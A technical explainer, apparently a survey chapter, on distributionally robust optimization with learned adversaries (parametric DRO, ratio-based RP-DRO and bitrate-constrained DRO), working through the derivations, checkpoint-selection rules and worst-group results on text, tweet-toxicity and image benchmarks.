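In the first case, the adversary can change the mean but must keep the variance at 1. The divergence of $N(\mu,1)$ from $N(0,1)$ is $\mu^2/2$, so the bound limits $\mu$ to between $-1$ and $1$. The expected loss is $1+\mu^2$, so its worst case is 2.

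The full KL ball allows any shape. Its worst case is proportional to $p \cdot \exp(x^2/\tau)$, which is another normal distribution with mean 0 and a larger variance $s^2$. The divergence is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s^2 - 1 - \log s^2\right)$$

and it reaches 0.5 at $s^2 \approx 3.15$. Since the mean is still 0, the expected loss equals the variance, 3.15.

The better set depends on how the data change. If a sensor drifts by 1, the restricted adversary's worst case equals the new loss, while the KL ball's worst case overstates it by more than half. But if the variance rises to 3, the loss is 3, above the restricted adversary's worst case of 2, even though this distribution lies inside the KL ball.

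In another method with the same name, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, fit a parametric model to the data and then take every distribution within a set distance of it. These distributions needn't belong to the parametric family. In the example above, with KL as the distance, they would fit the normal distribution, and the set would still include the widened one. Their bound on the excess loss over the best possible decision depends on the complexity of the fitted family and on how badly it misfits the true distribution, rather than on the complexity of the learner or a rate that worsens with the dimension of the data. The misfit term doesn't shrink as more data arrive, so the method should help most when data are scarce and the family fits well.

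### A generative model that only reweights

Michel and colleagues train the learner on the original training data and use the adversary's probabilities to weight the examples. They decided against training the learner on sentences sampled from the adversary because it would then have no other source of examples, and would get worse as soon as the adversary began to produce unrealistic sentences or wrong labels.

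The correct weight is the likelihood ratio $q_\psi/p$, but nobody knows $p$, the true probability of a sentence. In its place they use a copy of the adversary fitted to the training data in the ordinary way, by maximum likelihood. Call its parameters $\psi_0$. The learner then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}\;\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

The adversary starts as the initial model, so every weight is 1 at first and the learner's first step is the same as in ERM.

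Although its adversary is a generative model, parametric DRO is a reweighting method like ARL, and the learner never sees a generated sentence. The language model therefore doesn't need to write well, only to change the probabilities of the right examples. One drawback is that the weights are ratios to an imperfect estimate of $p$, so unlike true likelihood ratios, they may not average 1 over the data.

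### Replacing the adversary's objective

Training the adversary was harder, first because of the hard bound $\kappa$. Michel and colleagues replaced this bound with a KL penalty at a fixed temperature $\tau$ (a Lagrangian relaxation).

For a restricted family, a penalty isn't always a good substitute for a bound. The mean-only adversary from the example would maximize

$$1 + \mu^2 - \tau\,\frac{\mu^2}{2} = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{2}\right)\mu^2$$

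With $\tau$ above 2, the best choice is $\mu = 0$, so the adversary does nothing. With $\tau$ below 2, the mean grows without bound. No temperature singles out the hard bound's answer, $\mu = \pm 1$. For the full ball, by contrast, a temperature of about 2.93 reproduces the worst case exactly.

As derived earlier, maximizing the penalized objective amounts to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)$, where $q^* \propto p\,e^{\ell/\tau}$ is the free adversary's distribution. (With the learner's approximate weights, the exponent also contains the factor $p/q_{\psi_0}$, which Michel and colleagues treat as constant.) The KL divergence is an average over $q_\psi$, which itself changes during training, and gradients of such averages are known to be noisy. Computing it also requires $p$, which is unknown.

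Their solution is to swap the two arguments and minimize $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$. Written out, this is $\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log q^*] - \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log q_\psi]$, and only the second term depends on $\psi$. Replacing the average under $q^*$ with a weighted average under $p$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\psi) = -\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\big]$$

This is ordinary language-model training on the training set, except that each sentence has the weight $e^{\ell/\tau}/Z$. It needs no samples from the adversary and no density for $p$.

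Swapping the arguments of the divergence changes the solution, and Michel and colleagues call the swap a "rather crude approximation". Suppose that $q^*$ consists of two equal clusters of hard examples, centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and that the adversary is a normal distribution with variance 1 and a movable mean. The original divergence is smallest when the adversary's mean is close to the centre of one of the clusters, but the reversed divergence is smallest when it is 0, the mean of $q^*$, where there may be no hard examples.

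The two versions agree if the adversary can express $q^*$ exactly, because both divergences are then zero at $q^*$. But the method then reduces to the nonparametric one. The approximation therefore affects exactly the restricted adversaries that the method was meant to allow.

The new objective also means that the game is no longer zero-sum, because the adversary fits a language model to the weights that a free adversary would choose and doesn't directly maximize the learner's weighted loss. In the earlier 100-point example, those weights put 55% of the total on wrong labels. Any protection against noise has to come from the language model's failure to match them, for instance because it can't tell which sentences have wrong labels without memorizing them.

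Most of the experiments used a temperature of 0.01, which makes the target extremely concentrated. A difference of 0.1 in loss multiplies the weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. At that temperature, the penalty can hardly keep the adversary near the training distribution. The adversary more likely stays close because it starts there and takes small steps.

Michel and colleagues also approximate $Z$, the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$, because computing it exactly would require the loss on the whole training set at every step. An estimate from a single minibatch (the few dozen examples in one training step) would bias the factor $1/Z$, so they average over the last $k$ minibatches. This average may miss rare examples with huge weights if $k$ is too small, and it includes many out-of-date losses if $k$ is too large.

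Each training step updates both models at once, the learner on its weighted loss and the adversary on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. The learner uses Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts its step sizes. The adversary uses plain stochastic gradient descent, which was more stable in the paper's experiments.

### What the new objective did in a toy problem

Michel and colleagues tested the new objective on a problem simple enough that they could run the original game on it. They drew 10,000 points in the plane from two normally distributed domains, one with 50 times as many points as the other, and gave each domain a different boundary between the two classes. The learner was a logistic regression, which can't fit both boundaries. The adversary was a normal distribution of fixed width whose only parameters were the two coordinates of its centre.

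| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 49.8 |
| Bare game | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Game with a KL constraint | 76.6 | 58.4 |
| New adversary objective | 77.0 | 64.3 |

Without a KL constraint, the game between the learner and the adversary diverged every time, and the learner became useless on both domains. Adding the constraint helped on average, but the standard deviation of worst-domain accuracy over ten runs was 9.3 points, compared with 1.3 for the new objective.

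The form of this adversary suggests why. For a normal distribution of fixed width, the centre that minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the average of the training points, weighted by $e^{\ell/\tau}$. That average lies among the data at any temperature. The bare game doesn't constrain the centre this way, so its adversary can gain by moving ever further out. A weighted average can, however, fall between two hard regions, as described above. This test couldn't reveal that weakness because it had only one small domain to find.

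### Choosing a checkpoint without group labels

Ordinary training stops when the average loss on held-out validation data stops falling. That rule doesn't suit a method designed to accept worse average performance. The natural replacement is the worst-case validation loss, but computing it would require training a new adversary for every saved model (checkpoint).

Michel and colleagues reuse the adversaries they already have. After $T$ checkpoints there are $T$ learners and $T+1$ adversaries, counting the initial one. Their Minmax rule scores each learner by its highest weighted validation loss under any of these adversaries and keeps the learner with the lowest score:

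$$\min_{t}\;\max_{s}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\frac{q_{\psi_s}(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}\,\ell(\theta_t;x,y)$$

where $D$ is the validation set. A learner from early in training therefore has to do well against adversaries from late in training too.

Training only penalizes divergence from the data, so some adversaries may end up too far from it. The rule discards those whose estimated divergence on the validation set exceeds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, the value for an adversary that spreads all its weight evenly over a tenth of the data. By the formula for the KL divergence, an adversary within this limit could still put about 77% of the weight on a group that makes up 2.5% of the data. In the paper's tests, any threshold between $\log 5$ and $\log 20$ seemed to work.

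Storing every model would take too much space, so the method used in practice, Greedy-Minmax, keeps only the best learner so far and compares it with the newest one under all the adversaries to date. The adversaries don't need to be stored either, because their weights on the validation examples are enough to compute the scores. Hyperparameters are chosen in a similar way, by scoring the learners from two runs against the adversaries from both runs.

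Minmax needs no group labels, but it does not penalize a learner for failing on a group that no adversary ever puts weight on.

### A planted shortcut in movie reviews (BiasedSST)

The main test used BiasedSST, which Michel and colleagues built from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In the training and validation data, they put "so ," in front of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones. The addition doesn't change the sentiment, but it predicts the label well. The label and the presence or absence of "so ," define four groups. The two groups that break the pattern, positive with "so ," and negative without it, make up 5% of the data. In the test set, half the sentences of each class have the addition, so that every group is large enough to measure. To compute average accuracy, they weight the groups by their training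 proportions.

The learner was a small recurrent network. The adversary was a six-layer transformer of the same type as GPT-2, trained first on Wikipedia articles and then on the task's sentences. Each sentence given to the adversary began with a special token indicating its label.

A language model of this form computes a sentence's probability word by word, starting from the label, so it can upweight a whole group by changing the probability of one word. Raising the probability of "so" after the positive label from 5% to 50% gives every positive sentence that starts with "so" a weight of 10 and every other positive sentence a weight of about 0.53, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. To upweight scattered mislabelled sentences, the model would have to learn them one by one.

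The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs. The topic method is an earlier form of DRO whose uncertainty set contains mixtures of automatically detected topics.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 95.1 |
| Topic mixtures | 5.2 | 95.0 |
| KL ball | 28.1 | 92.5 |
| Parametric DRO | 35.0 | 84.2 |
| Parametric DRO, smaller adversary | 43.7 | 86.6 |
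| Group DRO | 67.7 | 77.9 |

ERM scores about the same as a rule that answers "negative" whenever a review starts with "so ," and ignores the rest of the review. That rule is right 95% of the time and always wrong on the two small groups. A learner that gives up this shortcut and judges the sentiment must therefore lose some average accuracy. Group DRO lost 17 points, while parametric DRO lost 11 and got about half of Group DRO's worst-group accuracy.

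The comparison with the KL ball is less clear. Parametric DRO was 7 points more accurate on the worst group but 8 points less accurate on average, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.4 points over the five runs. With so few runs, the worst-group lead could easily be chance. BiasedSST also suits the KL ball fairly well, since a learner that follows the shortcut has high losses mainly on the groups that contradict the shortcut.

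The smaller adversary, a one-layer recurrent network, provides better evidence. It was much worse than the transformer at predicting the next word, with a perplexity of 227 compared with 49.8 (lower is better). Yet the learner trained against it reached 43.7% on the worst group, with a smaller spread between runs and a higher average accuracy. Michel and colleagues take this as evidence that the weighting scheme works even with a mediocre generative model. The result is also consistent with the idea that a smaller adversary picks out broader groups. But the hyperparameter searches covered different settings in the two experiments, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

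The choice of checkpoint mattered as much as the choice of adversary. The next table shows worst-group validation accuracy for one hyperparameter setting under different stopping rules.

| Stopping rule | Worst-group validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best average accuracy | 0.0 |
| Minmax | 25.2 |
| Minmax with the divergence limit | 31.3 |
| Greedy-Minmax with the divergence limit | 32.2 |
| Best worst-group accuracy (needs labels) | 51.0 |

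Parametric DRO gives no benefit under the usual selection rule. Selecting with group labels would have given 51%, so training had produced a much more robust model than the one Greedy-Minmax chose. The paper gives the setting as $k=5$, but its Greedy-Minmax and group-label results here match those it reports elsewhere for $k=10$. In that other table, Greedy-Minmax reached 44.7% at $k=5$, which is much closer to the best available. The rule mattered less for choosing between hyperparameter settings, where average accuracy gave 31.0%, Minmax with the divergence limit 35.7% and group labels 38.3%.

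As suspected, the temperature had little effect in the same experiments. With stopping based on group labels, worst-group accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 50.9% as $\tau$ changed from 0.1 to 0.001. The adversary's learning rate had a much larger effect, with accuracies of 45.1% at $10^{-5}$, 50.4% at $10^{-4}$ and 38.7% at $10^{-3}$. In this setting, the adversary's step size seems to affect which distributions the learner faces more than the KL penalty does.

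### Toxic language and dialect

The shortcut in BiasedSST is artificial. For a more realistic test, Michel and colleagues used toxic tweet detection. Earlier work had found that toxic labels on tweets correlate with markers of the English spoken by minority groups, so a classifier can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

The toxicity detection experiments used two datasets of tweets. DWMW17 has 25,000 tweets, of which 6% are labelled hate speech, 76% offensive and 18% neither. FDCL18 has 100,000 tweets, of which 5% are labelled hateful, 27% abusive, 54% normal and 14% spam. Neither dataset records the author's dialect, so an automatic classifier assigned each tweet to one of four varieties of English (White-aligned, African American, Hispanic or other). The dialect labels correlate with self-reported race but are only a proxy for it. Combining them with the toxicity labels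 gives 12 groups on DWMW17 and 16 on FDCL18, and groups with fewer than 100 test examples were merged. The learner was a small recurrent network on DWMW17 and BERT, a large pretrained language model, on FDCL18.

They then compared two ways of choosing the checkpoint and hyperparameters. In the first, only Group DRO had group labels. In the second, the other methods could also use group labels, but only on the validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

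| Method | DWMW17, no labels | DWMW17, labels for selection | FDCL18, no labels | FDCL18, labels for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Topic mixtures | 45.3 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 34.8 |
| KL ball | 54.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 | 43.1 |
| Parametric DRO | 69.1 | 63.1 | 30.3 | 47.6 |
| Group DRO | 74.5 | 74.5 | 55.2 | 55.2 |

Parametric DRO succeeded most clearly on DWMW17. When model selection used no group labels, it beat the KL ball by 15 points on the worst group, and the standard deviation was below 2 points for each method. Its average accuracy (69.7%) was no lower than ERM's (69.4%). When selection did use group labels, the worst-group lead was still almost 14 points.

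Oddly, both methods scored lower on DWMW17 with the extra information than without it. Noise in model selection may be the reason. The dataset's 25,000 tweets are spread over 12 very unequal groups, so some groups in the validation set must be tiny, and the model with the best worst-group score may have achieved it by chance.

On FDCL18, parametric DRO's lead over the KL ball falls from about 13 points to about 4.5 when group labels are used to choose which trained models to keep. The labels were not used in training, but selecting with them raised the KL ball's score by 26 points. So the KL ball had already produced learners nearly as robust as parametric DRO's, but its label-free rule did not select them. Most of the 13-point lead therefore comes from better selection rather than better training. Selecting with labels also raised ERM's score by 14.5 points, more than parametric DRO had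 gained over ERM without them.

The remaining 4.5 points are within the noise, given standard deviations of 7.0 and 4.5 points over five runs. Parametric DRO did have higher average accuracy, 74.8% compared with 69.5%.

Better model selection is still useful when there are no group labels. The KL ball's version of Minmax weights validation tweets by their losses alone, so ambiguous or wrong labels can distort its choice. A language model's weights have to follow patterns in the text, which could make them a better guide to failures on real groups. If so, restricting the adversary helped on FDCL18 mainly by providing a better test of the learner. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from others, such as a poorly chosen radius for the ball.

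### Later results and practical limits

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) trained forecasting models on electricity data from California and tested them on other years and on Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. Parametric DRO had a mean squared error of 0.0259 averaged over 14 test sets, compared with 0.0288 for the KL ball and 0.0450 for ordinary training. It beat the KL ball on 13 of the 14 sets, although the two were almost tied on the hardest one (0.0820 and 0.0831). This supports the restricted adversary on a task with real shifts and no planted shortcut.

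But parametric DRO's advantage over much simpler methods was small. Ordinary training with extra examples from a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, had an error of 0.0271. Wen and Yang's method, which uses a diffusion model as the adversary, had an error of 0.0163. They attribute parametric DRO's weaker result partly to its approximations and partly to the KL divergence, which confines the adversary to examples that have nonzero probability under the training distribution. The comparison doesn't measure how much each contributed.

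The method also needs a generative model, such as a language model, that gives an exact probability for every example. Many image generators don't. Michel tried models that build an image step by step, as a language model builds a sentence, but found them too slow for parametric DRO. In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) raise the related objection that methods relying on likelihood ratios can't use a generator that provides only samples.

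Even for text, the adversary needs a lot of computation, because it must produce probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position in a sentence. It also adds a learning rate, a temperature and a normalizing window to tune. Michel and colleagues counted the computation and the tuning among the method's main drawbacks in 2022, when they replaced the language model with a network that outputs the likelihood ratio directly.

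## A network that outputs likelihood ratios (2022)

In parametric DRO, the learner uses only one number from the language model for each sentence, a likelihood ratio that serves as the sentence's weight. At the end of their 2021 paper, Michel and colleagues suggested that a network could output this ratio directly, and their 2022 method, ratio-based parametric DRO (RP-DRO), does so.

### From a score to a weight

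Michel and colleagues take any network $f_\psi(x,y)$ that gives an example a numerical score and weight the example in proportion to $e^{f_\psi}$, which is always positive. The weights must also average 1 over the data, which the method enforces separately. An ordinary image classifier can then serve as the adversary, so the method can be applied to photographs.

Exact normalization would divide each weight by the mean of $e^{f_\psi}$ over the whole training set, so the adversary would have to process all the data again after every update. RP-DRO normalizes within the minibatch. For a batch of $n$ examples with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the weights are

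$$r_i = \frac{n\,e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_n}}$$

and the two models play

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\psi\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\;-\;\tau\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\log r_i$$

The second term is the KL penalty. Both models update simultaneously at each step, the learner to lower the objective and the adversary to raise it.

If the adversary could choose each score freely, the best one would be $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant, which gives the same exponential weights as the free adversary. In effect, the adversary learns to predict the learner's loss from the example and its label. A network that can't predict the loss on a single example may still predict that a whole region has high losses, and the learner then trains with more weight on that region.

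This game is zero-sum again. Both terms are averages over a batch of real data, so RP-DRO needs neither the reversed KL divergence nor the running normalizer, which leaves $\tau$ as the only new setting to tune.

Michel and colleagues also tried a softer way of enforcing the average, called self-normalization. It uses $r_i = e^{f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}$ without dividing by anything, and subtracts a penalty from the adversary's objective when the weights in a batch don't average 1:

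$$\beta\left(\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)^2$$

This penalty only weakly limits the scale of the weights, because multiplying them all by $c$ multiplies the weighted loss by $c$ but increases the penalty only as $(\log c)^2$. With $\beta=1$ and a weighted loss of 0.5, weights 100 times too large raise the weighted loss by 49.5 and the penalty by only 21.2. The KL penalty, which grows as $c\log c$, eventually stops the adversary from gaining this way, so the effect of $\beta$ depends on $\tau$. A very large $\beta$ pushes the average weight in every possible batch toward 1. These averages can all equal 1 only if every weight is 1, which reduces training to ERM.

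On BiasedSST, the movie-review task with the planted "so ,", batch normalization did slightly better than the best setting of $\beta$ when the checkpoint was selected using Minmax. The two tied when it was selected using group labels. Michel and colleagues kept batch normalization, which was generally more stable and has no $\beta$ to tune.

### The cost of normalizing within a batch

With batch normalization, an example's weight depends on which other examples are in its batch. Suppose the adversary favours 5% of the data. A batch of 4 contains none of those examples about 81% of the time ($0.95^4$), and a batch of 64 about 4% of the time. If the other examples all have the same score, every example in a batch without the favoured ones gets a weight of 1, however low that score is. The learner then takes an ordinary ERM step.

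If $e^{f_\psi}$ is 19 times higher for a favoured 5% of the examples than for the rest, normalizing over the whole dataset gives the favoured examples half of the total weight. Normalizing within a batch weakens this effect, and the second and third columns of the table show the average result. The last two columns give the test accuracy that Michel and colleagues measured on BiasedSST, where the two groups that break the pattern also make up 5% of the data. They used $\tau=0.1$ and three runs per batch size (± is the standard deviation).

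| Batch size | Batches with no favoured example | Average share of weight (intended: 50%) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 16% | 37.5 ± 2.4 | 92.3 |
| 8 | 66% | 25% | 38.1 ± 2.1 | 91.6 |
| 16 | 44% | 35% | 41.7 ± 3.5 | 91.2 |
| 32 | 19% | 42% | 42.3 ± 0.7 | 89.8 |
| 64 | 4% | 46% | 44.2 ± 6.8 | 88.3 |
| 128 | 0.1% | 48% | 42.3 ± 7.9 | 88.2 |

ERM, with batches of 64, scored 33.0% on the worst group and 92.4% on average. The measured accuracies follow the calculation fairly well. Small batches bring the learner closer to ERM on both measures, and little changes once the batch is large enough to contain the favoured examples most of the time. But the differences between batch sizes above 16 are well within the noise, and changing the batch size also changes how the learner trains, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the normalization.

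The problem is more serious for rarer groups. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training images, and the image experiments used batches of 32. About 76% of such batches contain no blond man, so the group's average share of the weight can't exceed 24%. For waterbirds on land, the limit is about 31%. Both limits are still far above the groups' natural shares, but the adversary could only get near them by giving one or two images nearly all the weight in the batches where they appear. Michel and colleagues varied the batch size only on BiasedSST, so the effect of small batches on the image results is unknown.

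### Results on four benchmarks

The learner was a small recurrent network on BiasedSST, BERT on the FDCL18 tweets, and a ResNet-50 on the two image datasets. The ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had already been trained on a large photo collection. The adversary had the same architecture as the learner, except on FDCL18, where it was a smaller version of BERT to save computation. It used the learner's optimizer and learning rate, and only $\tau$ varied, over four values.

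Michel and colleagues compared RP-DRO with three nonparametric sets: the KL ball, the CVaR set, and a chi-squared ball, which limits the average squared deviation of the weights from 1. They chose checkpoints without group labels, using minmax stopping adapted to each adversary. Only Group DRO used the labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy over five runs.

| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
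|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 19.6 ± 7.0 | 68.3 ± 2.0 | 40.3 ± 2.3 |
| Chi-squared ball | 4.7 ± 1.6 | 15.7 ± 2.6 | 68.5 ± 0.7 | 41.8 ± 2.0 |
| CVaR | 24.4 ± 6.8 | 11.2 ± 7.6 | 44.7 ± 14.3 | 36.0 ± 7.5 |
| KL ball | 28.1 ± 2.2 | 17.5 ± 6.4 | 72.2 ± 1.0 | 43.3 ± 3.6 |
| Parametric DRO | 35.0 ± 9.4 | 30.3 ± 10.1 | – | – |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 ± 7.3 | 53.5 ± 1.7 | 73.5 ± 3.0 | 55.8 ± 9.2 |
| Group DRO | 67.7 ± 3.0 | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 85.6 ± 1.0 | 89.2 ± 0.9 |

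RP-DRO has the highest score on every dataset among the methods that don't use group labels. On Waterbirds it leads the KL ball by 1.3 points, too little to be evidence of a difference given the large spreads. On CelebA it leads by 12.5 points but still falls 33 points short of Group DRO (55.8% against 89.2%). On each of the image datasets, it closes about a third of the gap between ERM and Group DRO.

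RP-DRO does best on FDCL18, and this is probably the paper's strongest single result for a learned adversary. RP-DRO comes within 2 points of Group DRO, varies little between runs, and has a higher average accuracy (76.6% against 72.4%). Selection explained most of parametric DRO's lead over the KL ball on this dataset, but it can't explain all of RP-DRO's. When the KL ball is selected with group labels, it reaches 43.1%, which cuts RP-DRO's lead from 36 points to 10, even though RP-DRO was selected without them.

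CVaR did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets, and its Waterbirds score had a standard deviation of 14 points. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) also found that DRO performed poorly and was severely unstable on large, realistic tasks, and identified sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause.

### Two very different scores for ERM

ERM's worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST is 33.0% in the batch-size experiment and 2.2% in the main comparison. Its average accuracy is 92.4% in the first and 95.1% in the second. The ERM model in the main comparison still relies almost entirely on the "so ," shortcut, while the one in the batch-size experiment relies on it less.

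The likely reason is the choice of checkpoint. Michel and colleagues don't state which rule they used in the batch-size experiment, but in the label-noise test on the same dataset they kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy. That rule can change results a lot even when training stays the same, as it did for ERM on FDCL18 in the 2021 experiments.

This explanation doesn't easily fit RP-DRO's result. Group labels should have helped it too, but it scored 44.2% at a batch size of 64, less than its 50.7% in the main comparison. The fixed temperature may account for the lower score. Another possible explanation is that the two ERM models had different training settings. The main ERM score and its standard deviation are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so Michel and colleagues seem to have carried them over.

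RP-DRO's lead over ERM is 48.5 points in one experiment and 11.2 in the other. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what the adversary contributes to training on BiasedSST, because both models in that comparison come from the same experiment. An ERM score of 33.0% would also beat all three nonparametric methods in the main comparison and come within 2 points of parametric DRO.

Model selection also matters on other datasets. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that every method they compared did worse when models were selected by average validation accuracy rather than with group labels.

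### Label noise

Michel and colleagues suspected that a learned adversary does better because it can't easily fit noise. To test this, they replaced 0 to 50% of BiasedSST's training labels with random ones, in steps of 10 percentage points. They used one setting per method ($\tau=0.1$ for RP-DRO, $\kappa=1$ for the nonparametric sets) and averaged over five runs.

At 10% noise, average accuracy fell from roughly 85% to 65% for the nonparametric methods and by about 5 points for RP-DRO. In an earlier version of the experiment in Michel's thesis, RP-DRO fell from 88.0% to 75.9% at 20% noise, and the KL ball fell from 83.1% to 57.2%. At 50% noise, all methods were at chance. This suggests the "random" label was always the wrong one, since otherwise three quarters of the labels would still have been right.

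The result supports the hypothesis, but the setting was about as unfavourable to the KL ball as it could be. A divergence of 1 lets the adversary put up to 69% of the weight on the 10% of examples with wrong labels. A divergence of 0.51 is enough to put half the weight there, at which point the weighted labels carry no information and the best worst-case strategy is to assign every review a probability of 50%. Consistent with this, Michel and colleagues found that the nonparametric methods' accuracy fell quickly towards 50% in each group. With $\kappa=0.1$, one of the values they searched in the main experiments, the wrong labels could get at most 26% of the weight. Nobody has reported the comparison at that value.

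The selection rule, which keeps the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy, may have added to the damage. A model that guesses at random gets about 50% on every group, which is a better worst-group score than most of these methods achieve on clean data. The rule can therefore select a model that has learned very little, even when other checkpoints have much higher average accuracy.

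RP-DRO is meant to improve worst-group accuracy rather than average accuracy, and according to Michel's thesis, worst-group accuracy does seem to suffer under noise. The group sizes may explain why. Negative reviews that start with "so ," make up 47.5% of the data, and positive ones 2.5%. If a tenth of all labels flip, 4.75% of the data moves from the large group into the small one, where only 2.25% belongs. About two thirds of the reviews that look like the neglected group are then negative reviews labelled positive. Giving these reviews more weight still pushes the learner away from the shortcut, but also teaches it to misjudge the sentiment. The published paper is more favourable to RP-DRO than the thesis and reports that its accuracy declined slowly in all groups.

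Label noise can also concentrate in the small groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a method designed for noisy labels, which handles evenly spread errors well, degrades substantially in this case. On BiasedSST, such errors would move positive reviews with "so ," into the large negative group, where an adversary that works by region can't single them out. Michel and colleagues tested only evenly spread noise.

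The clean data give more direct evidence of which examples the adversary picks out. After one epoch of training, Michel and colleagues ranked the validation reviews by the adversary's weights and by the learner's loss. Positive reviews with "so ," made up 26% of the top tenth by weight and 9% of the top tenth by loss. This group is only about 2.5% of the data, so it could fill at most about a quarter of any top tenth. Ranking by weight therefore put nearly the entire group in the top tenth, while ranking by loss put little more than a third of it there. The ten reviews with the highest weights all belonged to the group. Those with the highest losses were mostly just hard to classify, like a negative one that reads "that's a cheat." These results come from a single checkpoint early in training, but they show that a learned adversary's weights can identify a planted group better than the loss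 does.

### Why doesn't the adversary copy the loss?

Michel and colleagues point out that this success is puzzling. The nonparametric weights are the exact solution of the adversary's problem, so a large enough adversary ought to approach them, including their noise. The adversary used on BiasedSST is large enough to come close, since it has the learner's architecture and its output for the label $y$ is the score. If it copied the learner's parameters and adjusted the last layer, the score could equal the learner's margin in favour of the opposite label, which ranks examples in the same order as the loss. The penalty would do little to prevent this, because at $\tau=0.1$ the nonparametric solution still gives an example about 150 times more weight than another whose loss is 0.5 lower.

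So capacity alone can't explain the gain. Michel and colleagues propose that the simultaneous updates explain it. The adversary takes one step for each step of the learner, and because the learner keeps changing, the adversary never reaches the solution that favours noisy or very difficult examples.

They tested this on a toy problem like the one from 2021, again with two domains and a linear learner. The adversary was either linear or a network with one hidden layer of 2 or 4 units, and took between 1 and 100 steps per learner update. As expected from the explanation, worst-domain accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and fell more for larger adversaries.

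Extra steps also made training unstable, which is another possible explanation. With one step each, the linear learner and linear adversary consistently converged to equal accuracy on both domains, but with 100 adversary steps training failed to converge. A linear adversary can't give each point its own weight however long it trains, so drift towards the nonparametric solution can't explain that failure. With 2 hidden units, extra steps also made training unstable and sometimes led to worse solutions. The larger adversaries may have drifted towards the nonparametric weights, or they may have made the game harder to solve. Michel and colleagues measured accuracy, which falls in both cases, but not how close the adversary's weights came to $e^{\ell/\tau}$.

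The test also differs a lot from the cases it is meant to explain. Its linear learner can't memorize wrong labels, its data had no added label noise, and its largest adversary had only 4 hidden units. The test shows that extra steps can hurt, but not that simultaneous updates protect a large adversary from noise. Showing that would require giving the BiasedSST adversary extra steps on noisy data and checking whether it puts more weight on the mislabeled examples.

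In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) use the same batch-normalized weights but restrict the adversary differently. They train an agent to reach goals shown as images, and the adversary gives rarely visited states more weight in training the model that encodes those images. The adversary takes several steps while that model stays fixed, the schedule that did worse in the toy test. To keep the adversary away from the nonparametric solution, they recommend shallow or regularized networks, whose scores change slowly as the input changes, so that similar examples get similar weights.

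## An explicit limit on the adversary's information (bitrate-constrained DRO, 2023)

RP-DRO limits how complicated the adversary's weighting can become only indirectly, through the size of the network and the length of training. Setlur, Dennis and colleagues introduced an explicit limit in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*. Their method, BR-DRO, allows only weightings that have a short description.

The limit rests on Setlur and colleagues' assumption that when the mix of groups in real data changes between training and use, the groups differ in something simple, such as a photo's background or lighting. They argue that this matches the way neural networks fail. Gradient descent favours simple features that classify most of the data correctly. If such a feature, like the background in Waterbirds, predicts the label in the majority but not in a minority, the network fails on the minority, and the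 same feature tells the two groups apart.

### Short and long descriptions

The definition starts from a prior $\pi$, a probability distribution over weighting functions that someone fixes before seeing the data. The adversary chooses its own distribution $\delta$ over these functions and uses their average. With a budget of $\gamma$, it can reach the class

$$\mathcal{W}(\gamma) = \{\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\delta}[w] \;:\; \mathrm{KL}(\delta\,\|\,\pi) \le \gamma\,\}$$

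This KL divergence compares distributions over weighting functions, while the KL penalty in the earlier methods compares $q$ with $p$. If the adversary uses a single function $w$, the divergence is $\log(1/\pi(w))$, the length of $w$'s description in a code that gives shorter descriptions to functions that are more likely under $\pi$.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible photos, each with 16 yes-or-no attributes such as "land background". Half of the prior's probability is split equally among the 32 rules that select photos with or without a given attribute, and the other half equally among all possible sets of ten photos. The rule "land background" then has probability 1/64 and takes 6 bits to specify (a $\gamma$ of about 4.2 with natural logarithms). A particular set of ten photos takes about 79 bits, because there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ such sets.

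With a budget of 6 bits, the adversary can put all its weight on the photos with a land background. If the ten mislabelled photos share no attribute, it can give the list of those photos a share of at most about 8% in its average, regardless of their losses.

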